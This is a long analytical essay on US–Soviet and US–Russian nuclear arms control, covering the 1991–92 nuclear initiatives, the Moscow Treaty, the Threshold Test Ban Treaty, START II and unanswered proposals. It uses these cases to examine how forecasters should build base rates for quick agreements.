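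Between December 1990 and December 1994, the US stockpile, including strategic weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. In a shorter paper with the same title as her earlier study, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) says the initiatives were "largely responsible" for the reductions of this period. Other figures suggest a smaller share. Corin cites estimates by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton, that the United States had 7,165 tactical weapons in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. Even if all that decline had come by 1994, it would account for only about half the fall in the stockpile. Much of the rest must have come from strategic weapons, some of which START would have removed anyway.

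Handler's estimates for the Soviet and Russian side are much less exact. He puts the number of Soviet tactical weapons at between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991, and the number of Russian ones at 3,590 in 2001. His figures imply that the two countries removed between 17,000 and 24,000 tactical weapons in ten years. Sokov and Potter put the total at 25,000 or more. All of these totals are larger than what any arms treaty had achieved, but they are uncertain by several thousand weapons.

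Critics say that both countries would have made these cuts without the initiatives. Washington had already retired several kinds of tactical weapon before 1991, and Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons would have become obsolete and been scrapped. The critics are probably right about many of the weapons, but their argument is less convincing about the timing. Pentagon officials had blocked the cut in artillery shells only a few months earlier. Gorbachev made his pledges while the Soviet state was falling apart, when a delay of a year or two could have left thousands more warheads in the new republics. Russia had withdrawn all its tactical weapons from those republics by the spring of 1992.

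### Whether Russia kept its pledges

At first the two governments exchanged detailed reports on their progress. The Russian reports gradually contained less information, and then the exchange stopped. From 1997 Russia and NATO shared percentages of weapons destroyed, but this too ended after the Kosovo war of 1999.

In April 2004 the Russian government said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent and had almost finished the reductions. That October it said it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, and a spokesman called them a gesture of goodwill. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who headed the Defence Ministry's nuclear warhead directorate, announced that Russia had destroyed its last ground-launched warheads. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia most likely completed its cuts two or three years after disowning the pledges. In February 2018 the foreign ministry said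 the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

Nobody outside the Russian government can check the figure of 75 per cent, because Moscow never published the number it started from. A cut of that size would leave 5,500 tactical weapons if the Soviet Union had 22,000 in 1991, and 3,750 if it had 15,000. Sources also disagree about the size of the promised cut. Verkhovtsev said that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had pledged 64 per cent, while the CIA's paper of November 1991, in the excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media, put Gorbachev's pledges alone at almost 75 per cent. The American figures do not match either. By Handler's account, the United States promised to destroy 850 warheads for its Lance missile and had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

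The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both leaders had said they would move naval weapons into central storage. American officials took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. Russian officials meant storage run by Verkhovtsev's directorate, whose sites could be at naval bases. Treaty negotiators would probably have noticed the difference and might have spent months arguing about it. In 1991 nobody had to define the term, so the dispute came later, when Washington had no treaty text to cite.

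Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* says that the State Department found Russia in compliance with the initiatives in 2022. But without inspections or agreed starting figures, neither that finding nor the earlier doubts could persuade someone who believed the opposite. Vladimir Putin has since said that Russia has deployed tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Whether this broke a pledge would depend on the type of weapon. Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to destroy all warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles but only half of the air-delivered weapons, and neither promised to keep weapons out of Belarus.

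### Was the speed worth it?

Sokov and Potter describe parallel statements as faster than a negotiated accord but less durable. They would have preferred a binding document with verification, but they still judge the initiatives a success because the cuts went deeper than those of any treaty and continued through changes in the political climate. Russia's reductions went on even after Moscow had said it was no longer bound, which supports the second point.

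Koch reports that none of the American officials she interviewed thought the initiatives had failed. They had been willing to make the cuts alone and had not expected Moscow to respond so fully, so they regarded even incomplete Russian cuts as far better than nothing. These officials were judging their own work, and by 2018 Koch no longer knew whether they still held that view. Their argument is sound for weapons the United States did not want, but weaker for weapons that had a use. Cheney's staff believed that short-range weapons overseas reassured allies, and *Following START*, an article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, concludes that Washington took significant risks by acting first.

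All three writers think nobody will repeat cuts on this scale. Koch also rules out reciprocal unilateral measures of any sort between Washington and Moscow under the conditions of 2018. But Sokov and Potter, one of whom took part in the START talks for the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry, think parallel statements could still work for confidence-building measures, such as a promise to keep military aircraft transponders on over the Baltic. They expect most of the resistance to come from Moscow, which prefers binding agreements. Their narrower claim is more useful for forecasting, because a government that makes such a promise gives up very little if the other side breaks its own.

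### Does an exchange of pledges count as an agreement?

Specialists disagree about whether the initiatives count as arms control agreements. Woolf (2018), in *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, writes that past US–Russian arms control agreements have not limited nonstrategic nuclear weapons, which implies that the initiatives were not agreements. Arms Control Today calls them "a set of arms control agreements". The U.S. Department of State (2023) covers them in its yearly report on whether countries are keeping their agreements and commitments, but they could be included as either.

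There is a reasonable case for counting the initiatives as an agreement. Gorbachev answered Bush's requests point by point, officials from both sides met in Moscow to discuss how to carry out the cuts, and they agreed to keep each other informed. Koch says both governments considered their pledges firm political commitments at the time. But Bush's cuts did not depend on Gorbachev's, the two leaders' lists of cuts differed, and the two sides had no shared understanding of central storage.

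The initiatives count for a forecasting question about whether two governments have publicly committed themselves to matching restraint, but not for one that requires a signed or jointly issued document. The exchange took 30 days, from Bush's order to Gorbachev's speech. A forecaster who includes it in a base rate should also include unilateral steps that the other side did not match, which are easy to overlook because they produced no named agreement. For example, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests from August 1985 to February 1987 and again from November 1989 to October 1990, and the United States went on testing both times.

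A recent case is harder to classify. New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump said that day that the United States should negotiate a new treaty instead of extending the old one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Russian officials said six days later that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. If American forces stay below those limits, both countries will be acting as though they had an agreement, although only Russia has promised to observe the limits.

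## A treaty that wrote down existing plans: the 2002 Moscow Treaty

On 13 November 2001, at the White House with Vladimir Putin, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next ten years. He planned to do this without a treaty, as his father had done with short-range weapons in 1991. Putin wanted a binding text and got one six months later, but it required very little beyond what the two presidents had already announced.

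Bush told reporters that the new relationship didn't need "endless hours of arms control discussions", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2001). He said he had shaken Putin's hand and would "write it down on a piece of paper" if necessary. Putin had just said Russia was ready to put the cuts "in a treaty form", with verification.

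### What each side wanted

Bush's figure came from a Pentagon review of how many nuclear weapons the country needed. Putin had suggested a limit of 1,500 warheads each. Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles as fast as it retired them, and a treaty would commit the United States to reducing its arsenal too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* describes the opening positions. Moscow wanted a treaty modelled on START, with similar rules for counting warheads and destroying missiles but a lower limit. It also wanted a statement that American missile defences would not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Washington preferred an exchange of letters stating each side's plans, perhaps with a declaration on sharing information. It rejected any limit on missile defence.

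When talks began in January 2002, the Pentagon had just made clear that it would store many of the warheads it removed. Russia then demanded that both sides destroy such warheads, because the United States could otherwise put them back on its missiles.

### Why Washington accepted a treaty

Bush had a reason to give Putin something, because he wanted to build missile defences that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), which summarises declassified transcripts, reports that on 8 November 2001 Bush told Putin the United States would withdraw from the treaty unless Russia let it test defences in violation of the treaty. Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December. The same day, Putin called for a legally binding agreement on cuts to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads.

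The Pentagon opposed any binding limit because it wanted to be free to enlarge the force again. But Colin Powell, now secretary of state, thought a binding agreement would help Putin answer Russian critics of his support for the American war on terrorism. In early February Powell told the Senate that the agreement would be binding, and in March Bush said there should be "a document that outlives both of us".

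The agreement could still be either a treaty or an executive agreement approved by both houses of Congress. In a mid-March letter, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, senior senators from opposing parties, insisted on a treaty so that the Senate could vote on it. According to one official, the letter helped change the administration's position. By the time Bush announced the treaty on 13 May, he knew that it would not interfere with American plans.

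### What Russia gave up

Counting rules were the hardest issue. Under START, each type of missile or bomber counted as an agreed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried. Russia wanted to count the maximum number of warheads each could carry, so that a country could lower its total only by destroying missiles, submarines or bombers. The United States wanted to count only "operationally deployed" warheads.

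The American plan depended on this choice. The Navy was converting four Trident submarines to carry conventional missiles, two more would be in overhaul at any time, and the Air Force had assigned many bombers to non-nuclear units. Russia's rules would have counted every weapon these submarines and bombers could carry, which would have put the planned force at nearly 4,000 warheads, above a limit of 2,200.

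*U.S. and Russia at Odds Over Strategic Reductions Agreement* (Bleek 2002) reports that in late April, officials on both sides doubted they would finish the treaty before the May summit. A few days later, Russia apparently accepted the American counting method, which allowed the treaty to go ahead.

Russia had already softened its demand on stored warheads in March, when its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said the two sides could store them "for some period of time". Russian negotiators then sought limits on missiles and bombers instead, since a stored warhead is much less of a threat without a missile to carry it. The United States refused that too. The statement on missile defence went into a separate declaration, which promised exchanges of information and visits to tests but set no limits.

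The United States made smaller concessions. It dropped a proposal to let either side exceed the limit on 45 days' notice, which it no longer needed because the limit in the final treaty did not apply until the end of 2012.

Russia did get some benefit beyond the signature. The new treaty did not ban land-based missiles with several warheads, as START II would have. Under that ban, Russia could have reached its permitted total only by building hundreds of single-warhead missiles it could not afford. Russian officials also valued having their country treated as an equal in arms control when it no longer matched the United States in wealth or conventional forces.

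### The text, article by article

The treaty has five articles and fewer than 500 words, while START runs to several hundred pages. The two governments could not agree on a common title. American officials reportedly avoided the word "arms" because it might imply destroying missiles, but the Russian title needed a noun, so it refers to reducing "potentials".

The treaty's only limit, in Article I, required each country to have no more than "1700-2200" strategic warheads by 31 December 2012. The range came from Bush's announcement, although Russian negotiators had asked for a single number. In practice the limit was 2,200, because a country with that many warheads complied.

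Article I does not define the warheads it limits, but refers to Bush's statement of 13 November and two by Putin. The administration's explanation to the Senate, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), said the United States would count warheads on missiles in their launchers, and weapons loaded on heavy bombers or stored at bomber bases, apart from a few spares. Putin's statements contain no counting method. Two days before the signing, the Russian foreign ministry rejected the American interpretation, as Bleek (2002) reported in *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces*. The two presidents signed anyway, so each country could count in its own way. Article I also lets each side choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers.

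Article II states that START remains in force but does not adopt START's inspections for the new limit. The presidents did that in a separate declaration, which called START's provisions "the foundation" for confidence in further cuts. But the inspections suited START's counting rules. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than its agreed number, but might not be able to tell whether it carried fewer. For example, the US Navy put a cover with eight spaces over the warheads of a Trident missile, and an inspector could not see how many spaces were full. START was also due to expire in December 2009, three years before the new limit applied.

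Article III sets up a commission to meet at least twice a year. Russian officials hoped to use it to settle the questions of counting and storage, but those talks never took place. Article V provides for registering the treaty with the United Nations.

Article IV requires ratification and keeps the treaty in force until 31 December 2012, unless the parties extend or replace it. It also lets either side withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. START required six months' notice and, like the 1963 test ban, allowed withdrawal only in response to "extraordinary events".

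Articles I and IV meant that the limit would apply only on the day the treaty expired. Until then, each country could keep as many warheads as START allowed, and even increase its forces for a time. Some critics concluded that nobody could violate the treaty. An American official told Bleek that a country could do so by making compliance impossible. For instance, if it still had 5,000 warheads on its missiles in the last week of 2012, it could hardly remove enough of them in time. Even on this reading, a country could do almost anything for several years and still claim that it would comply.

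### How a warhead could leave the count

Suppose a Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, carries three warheads, and technicians move two of them into storage at the missile base. Under the American counting method, the missile now counts as one warhead instead of three, although it is still in its silo and all three warheads still exist. If the Air Force did this to 100 missiles, it would lower the total by 200 without destroying anything. The treaty would allow technicians to put the warheads back later, as long as the total was within the limit on the last day of 2012.

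The administration planned to keep this option. It expected to have 2,200 deployed warheads and another 2,400 in a "responsive capability" by 2012. It could return some of the 2,400 to deployment within weeks or months, and all of them within three years.

The Air Force did reuse warheads from missiles it had retired. It finished retiring its Peacekeeper missiles in September 2005, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force deployed the first refurbished Peacekeeper warhead on a Minuteman III in October 2006. This was done to modernise the Minuteman, not to enlarge the force, and the American total kept falling.

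### Ratification and replacement

The Senate approved the treaty on 6 March 2003 by 95 votes to 0. Republicans liked the freedom it left the United States, and Democrats were glad that the administration had signed an arms control treaty at all. Senators were more divided over amendments. According to the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6* (2003), they voted 50 to 44 against an amendment requiring their consent to any withdrawal, and 50 to 45 against another on compliance reports.

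The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, put off its debate when the United States invaded Iraq that month. It approved the treaty on 14 May by 294 votes to 134, according to the Acronym Institute's *Russian Duma Ratification of the Moscow Treaty, May 14* (2003). The ratification law reportedly named two situations in which Russia should consider withdrawing: a large build-up of strategic forces by other countries and a missile defence that could seriously weaken Russia's deterrent.

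The treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003. New START replaced it on 5 February 2011, almost 23 months before the limit of 2,200 would have applied, so neither country ever had to meet the treaty's one numerical obligation.

### How far the forces fell

Both countries had cut deeply by then, but their totals are hard to compare.

| Date | United States | Russia | Method of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
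| 2002 | About 7,100 | Close to 6,000 | Warheads that each force could deploy |
| February 2009 | 2,203 | About 2,700 | American definition for the United States; outside estimate for Russia |
| December 2009 | 1,968 | Not published | American definition |
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | New START rules, with each bomber counted as one warhead |

The United States reached the treaty's limit of 2,200 warheads nearly four years early, according to *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* (Kristensen 2009). Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* estimates that the country had about 1,950 warheads in February 2011 by the older counting method, which included weapons stored at bomber bases.

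Russia's position is less certain. Its 1,537 warheads included one for each of its 76 bombers, which left 1,461 on missiles. By the American definition, Russia would have exceeded 2,200 if it kept more than 739 weapons at its bomber bases, or about ten for each bomber, and each bomber could carry up to 16. But Russia had never agreed to use that definition, so even a total above 2,200 would not have settled whether it was on course to comply.

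These reductions are weak evidence that the treaty worked, because both governments had planned most of them beforehand. The United States also cut its total stockpile almost in half between 2004 and 2007, which the treaty did not require. Many of the warheads removed from the stockpile were still intact in 2009, when Kristensen estimated that about 4,200 were waiting for dismantlement.

### Was it worth signing?

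Ivo Daalder of the Brookings Institution criticized the treaty in *One Day Wonder* (The American Prospect, 2002), arguing that it bound the two countries for a single day and gave the Bush administration the freedom it had wanted from the start. A senior official had told the *New York Times* that the agreed cuts were "what we wanted to do anyway".

Daalder also thought ten years was far too long. If the two sides only had to move warheads into storage, they could finish by 2004. The United States had already taken more than 4,000 tactical weapons out of service in nine months in 1991 and 1992. Other critics worried that terrorists might steal or buy stored Russian warheads. Biden complained that the treaty did not require either side to destroy anything, but he then helped steer it through the Senate without amendments.

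Supporters replied that the two countries no longer needed to regulate each other's forces in detail. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said the treaty "codifies" levels the presidents had chosen independently. Richard Perle, a determined opponent of earlier arms control, liked it for that reason. "Agreements between friends should be short," he told a columnist in the Lawrence Journal-World (2002).

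Writing existing plans into a treaty can still be useful. Unlike an announcement, the treaty bound the next president unless he formally withdrew, which gave Russia some assurance that American forces would fall along with its own. But that assurance was hardly tested on the American side, because the United States reached 2,200 warheads about two weeks after Bush left office.

The treaty did less to show each side what the other was doing. The commission rarely met, and a separate working group on transparency met only four times before the governments disbanded it. When START expired in December 2009, its inspections ended, and New START did not enter into force for another 14 months.

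Supporters also said the treaty helped keep relations workable. On the day of the Duma vote, Powell called it proof that the two countries could cooperate despite their quarrel over Iraq. The vote does show that cooperation had survived the quarrel, but the treaty may not have been the reason. According to Meduza, Putin had told Bush by phone two days before the invasion that their personal relations mattered even more to him than the dispute. Relations worsened over the following years, with the treaty still in force.

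Brandon Cortino, a nuclear policy specialist at the Institute for Security and Technology, studied the treaty with three colleagues and interviewed people connected with the talks. In *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino 2025), he calls it "something of a consolation prize" for Russia after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. This describes the treaty's binding form better than its cuts, because Bush announced the cuts a month before the withdrawal and the Pentagon's review had already found that the United States did not need the extra warheads.

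Cortino also calls the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". It was legally binding, but the phrase fits because the treaty had no inspections of its own and let each side decide what to count. He reports that the two governments meant to work out verification after signing but wanted different systems, and made no progress until they began discussing a successor to START in 2006. He still thinks the treaty achieved its aim, which is fair if the aim was to record cuts that both presidents wanted and give Putin a success to show at home.

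Cortino wants future treaties to address the use of AI in nuclear command systems. The Moscow Treaty would be a useful precedent for such a treaty only if the governments involved had already announced compatible plans, as Bush and Putin had. Before their negotiators first met, each had named a range for warheads with the same upper limit, 2,200.

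## Quick agreements that stalled after signature, and proposals that went unanswered

People usually cite the Hotline, the test ban, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the nuclear initiatives and the Moscow Treaty because Washington and Moscow concluded them quickly, and all five took effect. A forecaster who starts from this list will overestimate a new proposal's chances, because the list leaves out agreements that were slow or stalled and proposals that were refused.

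### How a list of successes misleads

Choosing agreements because they were quick creates a selection effect, a distortion that comes from picking cases by the outcome being studied. The resulting list can show that Washington and Moscow were able to settle a small matter in a few months, but not how often they did so, because it leaves out the small matters that took them years.

A list of every concluded agreement, fast or slow, would correct that mistake but would still omit proposals that the other side refused or never answered. Histories tend to leave these out because they have no signing date and often no name. Yet when a government makes a proposal, nobody knows whether the other side will refuse or ignore it.

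Suppose two countries share a river, and over 30 years their governments propose 20 small agreements to each other, on matters such as flood warnings, dredging and ferry lights. Six proposals get no answer. The governments open talks on the other 14 and sign 12 agreements, five of them within a year of the proposal. One of those five then stalls because a parliament never votes on it.

| What the forecaster counts | Quick agreements | Share |
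|---|---|---|
| Agreements known for being quick | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| All signed agreements | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| All proposals that led to talks | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| All proposals | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| All proposals, leaving out the quick agreement that stalled | 4 of 20 | 20% |

All five figures describe the same process, and, as with start points, the right one depends on the stage the present case has reached. Once talks are open, 36 per cent is a better guide than 25 per cent. A forecaster predicting whether an agreement will operate must also allow for agreements that stall after signature.

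Nobody can confidently complete this table for the United States and the Soviet Union because so many proposals left few records, but several well-documented cases belong in it.

### Sixteen years for a treaty written in weeks

In March 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed in principle to ban underground nuclear tests above a certain size. A summit was due that summer. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that he and his colleagues flew to Moscow for "a few days" of "technical discussions" but stayed for five weeks and wrote a complete treaty. Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the work took about three weeks.

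Both countries had nearly finished developing their most powerful warheads, so they had much less need for very large tests. The delegations also set aside the two hardest questions. They printed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with a blank space for the limit on explosive yield. At the summit, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev filled in 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and they signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. The delegations left explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, to a separate treaty, which took another year and a half to negotiate.

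The treaty's weak point was that each country had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismographs. An explosion in the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal than one of the same size in the softer rock of Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. The negotiators knew this and wrote a protocol requiring each side to give the other geological data and the true size of some past explosions. But according to Ifft, the two governments were to share this information only when they exchanged ratifications. Without the data, American critics could allege cheating and scientists could not refute them, which made ratification even harder.

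The allegations appeared in newspaper columns, often through leaks, and in reports such as the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Timerbaev counts 13 American inquiries to Moscow about suspected breaches between 1976 and 1985, and eight Soviet inquiries to Washington. American seismologists eventually accepted a British method that gave lower yield estimates for the Soviet tests. Ifft says it is still unclear whether either country exceeded the limit. He adds that the treaty had little support in Washington, because supporters of testing feared it would lead to a full ban, while those who wanted a full ban feared it would delay one.

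In 1986 President Reagan offered to discuss further limits on testing if Mikhail Gorbachev would first help solve the measurement problem. Talks began the next year, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. New protocols, signed in June 1990, allowed inspectors to take such measurements regularly. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

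Both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway, so whether the treaty counts as a quick success depends on the end point a forecaster chooses. Ifft cites the five weeks in Moscow as proof that arms control talks need not be long and painful, and he does not think the later "fixing" of the treaty weakens his case. He is right about the talks, but the negotiators saved time in 1974 partly by accepting a measurement method that the Senate would not trust and their successors had to replace.

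### START II and the cost of waiting

START II was a large arms-limitation treaty that was signed quickly. It would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed on its outline in June 1992 and signed it on 3 January 1993. Large treaties, like narrow ones, can therefore be signed quickly, and a forecaster who assumes that they all take years to negotiate is also relying on a selective set of cases.

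The treaty then waited for approval from both legislatures. The Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* shows that the US Senate approved it in January 1996, by 87 votes to 4. Yeltsin did not send it to the Duma until June 1995, and many members disliked it, partly because Russia could not afford the single-warhead missiles that it would have needed under the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members also linked the treaty to NATO expansion and American missile defence plans.

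In 1997 the two governments agreed to give Russia five more years to make the cuts, but that change also needed approval. The Duma postponed a vote in December 1998 after American and British air strikes on Iraq, and another in April 1999 after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. It approved the treaty in April 2000, by 288 votes to 131.

Boese (2002) explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that Russian politicians had by then come to see START II as a way to protect the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Russian ratification law therefore allowed START II to enter into force only if the United States approved several 1997 agreements, some of which concerned that treaty. The Senate never approved them. The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it.

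Both legislatures voted for START II, but they never approved the same package. The treaty was also delayed by disputes over air strikes on Iraq and Yugoslavia, which had nothing to do with strategic missiles. Unrelated disputes can hold up any treaty that needs a vote, and the longer it waits, the more of them there will be. An executive agreement that binds both sides on signature avoids this risk, though it can still fail.

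### A warning centre that never opened

In 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Three years later Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their countries' missile-warning systems. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum in Moscow on 4 June 2000 to set up a joint centre there. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 Americans and 19 Russians were to run it day and night, with 62 more Russians in support.

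The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) was narrow. It dealt with one subject, limited nobody's weapons and involved no inspections. Under Article 19, it entered into force on signature, without waiting for ratification, and was to last ten years, but the centre never opened.

Early on, Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the building work, but American officials feared setting a precedent for other projects. In 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar that the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two governments settled these points within two months, Fox News reported.

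The two sides had still not settled these disputes in June 2008, when the memorandum had less than two years left to run. That month Jamison went to Moscow as deputy head of an American delegation to discuss liability. The U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a cable to the embassy in Moscow, reports that Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russian side, asked what damage the Americans had in mind. They suggested a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, or an accident in the car park. Bavykin was willing to recommend that the two governments promise not to sue each other, but not that they exempt contractors, because his ministry could not defend that in the Duma. A Russian colonel wanted the tax exemption to cover "necessary" equipment instead of "any" equipment.

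Larger disputes also got in the way. Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, writes that tax and liability problems held up the centre first, followed by Russian concern about American missile defences. In December 2000 the two governments signed a companion agreement to notify each other of missile and space launches. Alberque and colleagues report that Russia refused to carry it out while the United States went ahead with defences in Europe. Talks on the centre continued under Barack Obama, but the two sides abandoned them after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

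Two governments that badly wanted the centre could surely have agreed on terms for contractors in eight years, so the legal dispute probably lasted because neither leadership cared enough to end it. Some experts also doubted the centre's value. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not rely on American data in a crisis.

The delay also held back the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political commitment under which countries announce their missile launches in advance. The United States had joined the code but put off sending notices until its agreements with Russia were working. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010.

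The 2000 memorandum left tax and liability to be settled after signature. The Hotline's negotiators, by contrast, had agreed on who would pay for what before signing, and the link was working ten weeks later. For forecasters, the amount of practical work left after signature may be as useful a warning of delay as the need for a Senate vote.

### Refused, ignored or postponed

The best-known rejected proposal is Open Skies. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit. Nikita Khrushchev refused. According to a chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, the United States gave a United Nations subcommittee an outline plan in August and offered in October to include American bases overseas, but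 the Soviet Union did not accept.

Open Skies should count against the idea that proposals in general succeed, but it is weak evidence about narrow ones, because it would have created one of the most intrusive inspection systems anyone had suggested. It is also unclear how much Eisenhower expected the Soviet Union to accept. According to the article *Open Skies*, he meant the plan partly as a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. Governments sometimes make proposals mainly to show that the other side will refuse them. A forecaster who counted every such proposal as a failed negotiation would overcorrect, replacing a base rate that was too high with one that was too low.

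Some refused proposals were much more modest. In November 1982 Reagan proposed that each side notify the other before every test of a long-range missile. The Soviet Union would not consider the idea apart from a full treaty on strategic arms. During the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet Union had made proposals of its own, including joint action against an attack by a third country and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents that came out of those talks contains none of them.

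Other openings hardly appear in the record. In April 2008 George W. Bush told Putin he was worried somebody might misread a missile test and start a nuclear war. Both men were hopeful they could reach some understanding. Alberque and colleagues cite the American notes of the meeting but found no evidence that they did. If the White House had kept those notes secret, nobody outside the two governments could have counted this case.

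An unanswered proposal has not necessarily failed. A historian writing in 1969 would have listed the American offer of talks on incidents at sea as a failure, and one writing in 1987 would have listed missile notifications the same way, but both later became agreements. It is more accurate to record such a proposal as pending, and note how long it has been pending, than to record it as refused.

### Narrow agreements that did take effect

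The list of five familiar agreements also omits some successes, such as the agreement on nuclear accidents that the two governments signed on 30 September 1971. Each promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems if these created such a risk, and to give notice of missile launches beyond their own territory in the other's direction. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes how a working group within the strategic arms talks had settled the main points by the summer of 1971. The talks had begun less than two years earlier, and the agreement took effect on signature.

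The time it took to agree on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange arms control notices, depends on how it is counted. A group of American senators and experts proposed something similar in November 1983. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study the idea in November 1985, and experts met informally twice in 1986. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the formal negotiations took place on 13 January and 3–4 May 1987. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September, and the centres opened the following April. A forecaster could reasonably report three days of formal negotiation, or measure the time to signature as eight months from the first formal session, 22 months from the agreement to study the idea, or almost four years from the 1983 proposal.

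The range is even wider for missile notifications. In mid-May 1988 the United States suggested taking Reagan's 1982 idea for notice of missile launches out of the unfinished START treaty and making it a separate agreement. The two sides already had very similar wording in the START draft. The Soviet delegation accepted on 29 May, and the foreign ministers signed two days later (Reagan Library, 1988). The agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. It took about two weeks from the US suggestion, and about five and a half years from Reagan's original offer.

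That agreement has outlasted most of the related treaties. Russia said in 2023 that it was still sending launch notices, even though it had stopped carrying out New START. In 1989 the two governments also took a provision on large strategic bomber exercises out of the START talks and made it a separate agreement, which remains in force. A similar clause on missile launches in SALT II (1979) never entered into force because the United States did not ratify the treaty.

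The agreement on dangerous military activities, signed in Moscow on 12 June 1989, covers troops and aircraft that stray across a border, lasers that can blind people, interference in command networks, and operations in tense areas where both sides have forces. According to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, this was the first time military officers had led the negotiations. The agreement took effect on 1 January 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* gives these dates but not when the talks began, so the case counts as an agreement that took effect but provides no evidence of how quickly it was negotiated.

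None of these agreements needed a Senate vote, and only the one on the centres required new offices and equipment. Each government ran its own centre in its own capital, so neither had to tax or insure the other's building.

### What 128 agreements show about ratification

*Signed but Not Sealed* (2026) studies the "ratification gap", the share of countries that sign an agreement but do not ratify it. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues did the study at a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. Most of these agreements have nothing to do with US–Soviet relations.

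The gap is concentrated in a few agreements. In the database, it is 28 per cent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty. These figures are somewhat uncertain. In more recent United Nations records, which the team also cites, 25 of the Arms Trade Treaty's 143 signatories, or about 17 per cent, have yet to ratify. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has a gap of 100 per cent, but only because its negotiators designed it as a political commitment that nobody had to ratify.

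The team then tested whether the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or having two parties rather than many might explain the gap. None had a statistically significant relationship with it. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably matters more, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases because the database does not measure domestic politics.

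The history of START II supports them, and the history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty partly does. Politics in Washington held up the threshold treaty, but its weak verification gave opponents their best argument, and stronger verification finally got it ratified. This fits the slight tendency in the data. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove that an agreement's design has no effect, particularly when a few agreements account for most of the gap.

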